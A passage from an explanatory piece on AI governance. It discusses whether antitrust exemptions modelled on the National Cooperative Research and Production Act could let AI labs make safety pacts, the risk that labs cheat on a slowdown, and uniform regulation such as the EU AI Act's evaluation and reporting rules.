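Felstead proposes clearer guidance from regulators and new legislation modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research. One possible model is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under it, courts judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Companies that notify the government of a venture also pay ordinary damages instead of triple damages if they lose a private lawsuit.

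This kind of protection would probably help most with shared tests and standards. Whether it would cover an agreement to slow down, the kind of agreement that could affect the race most, is less clear. Gan thinks regulators could distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Labs could use a safety pact to protect their profits, and Ash's staff, who see little danger, would be quick to suspect Birch of wanting one for that reason.

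An exemption would also leave labs with a reason to cheat. If they all slowed equally, their positions in the race would stay the same, and a lab that secretly sped up would improve its chance of winning. A pact would therefore need evaluators inside every lab, or measurements that rivals could check.

Governments can avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the same rule on every lab, because the labs then don't have to make a deal with one another. Felstead points to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report to regulators. According to the White House accord, its four layers might eventually become law. Every lab would then have to undergo the audits, but managers would still decide how fast to develop AI.
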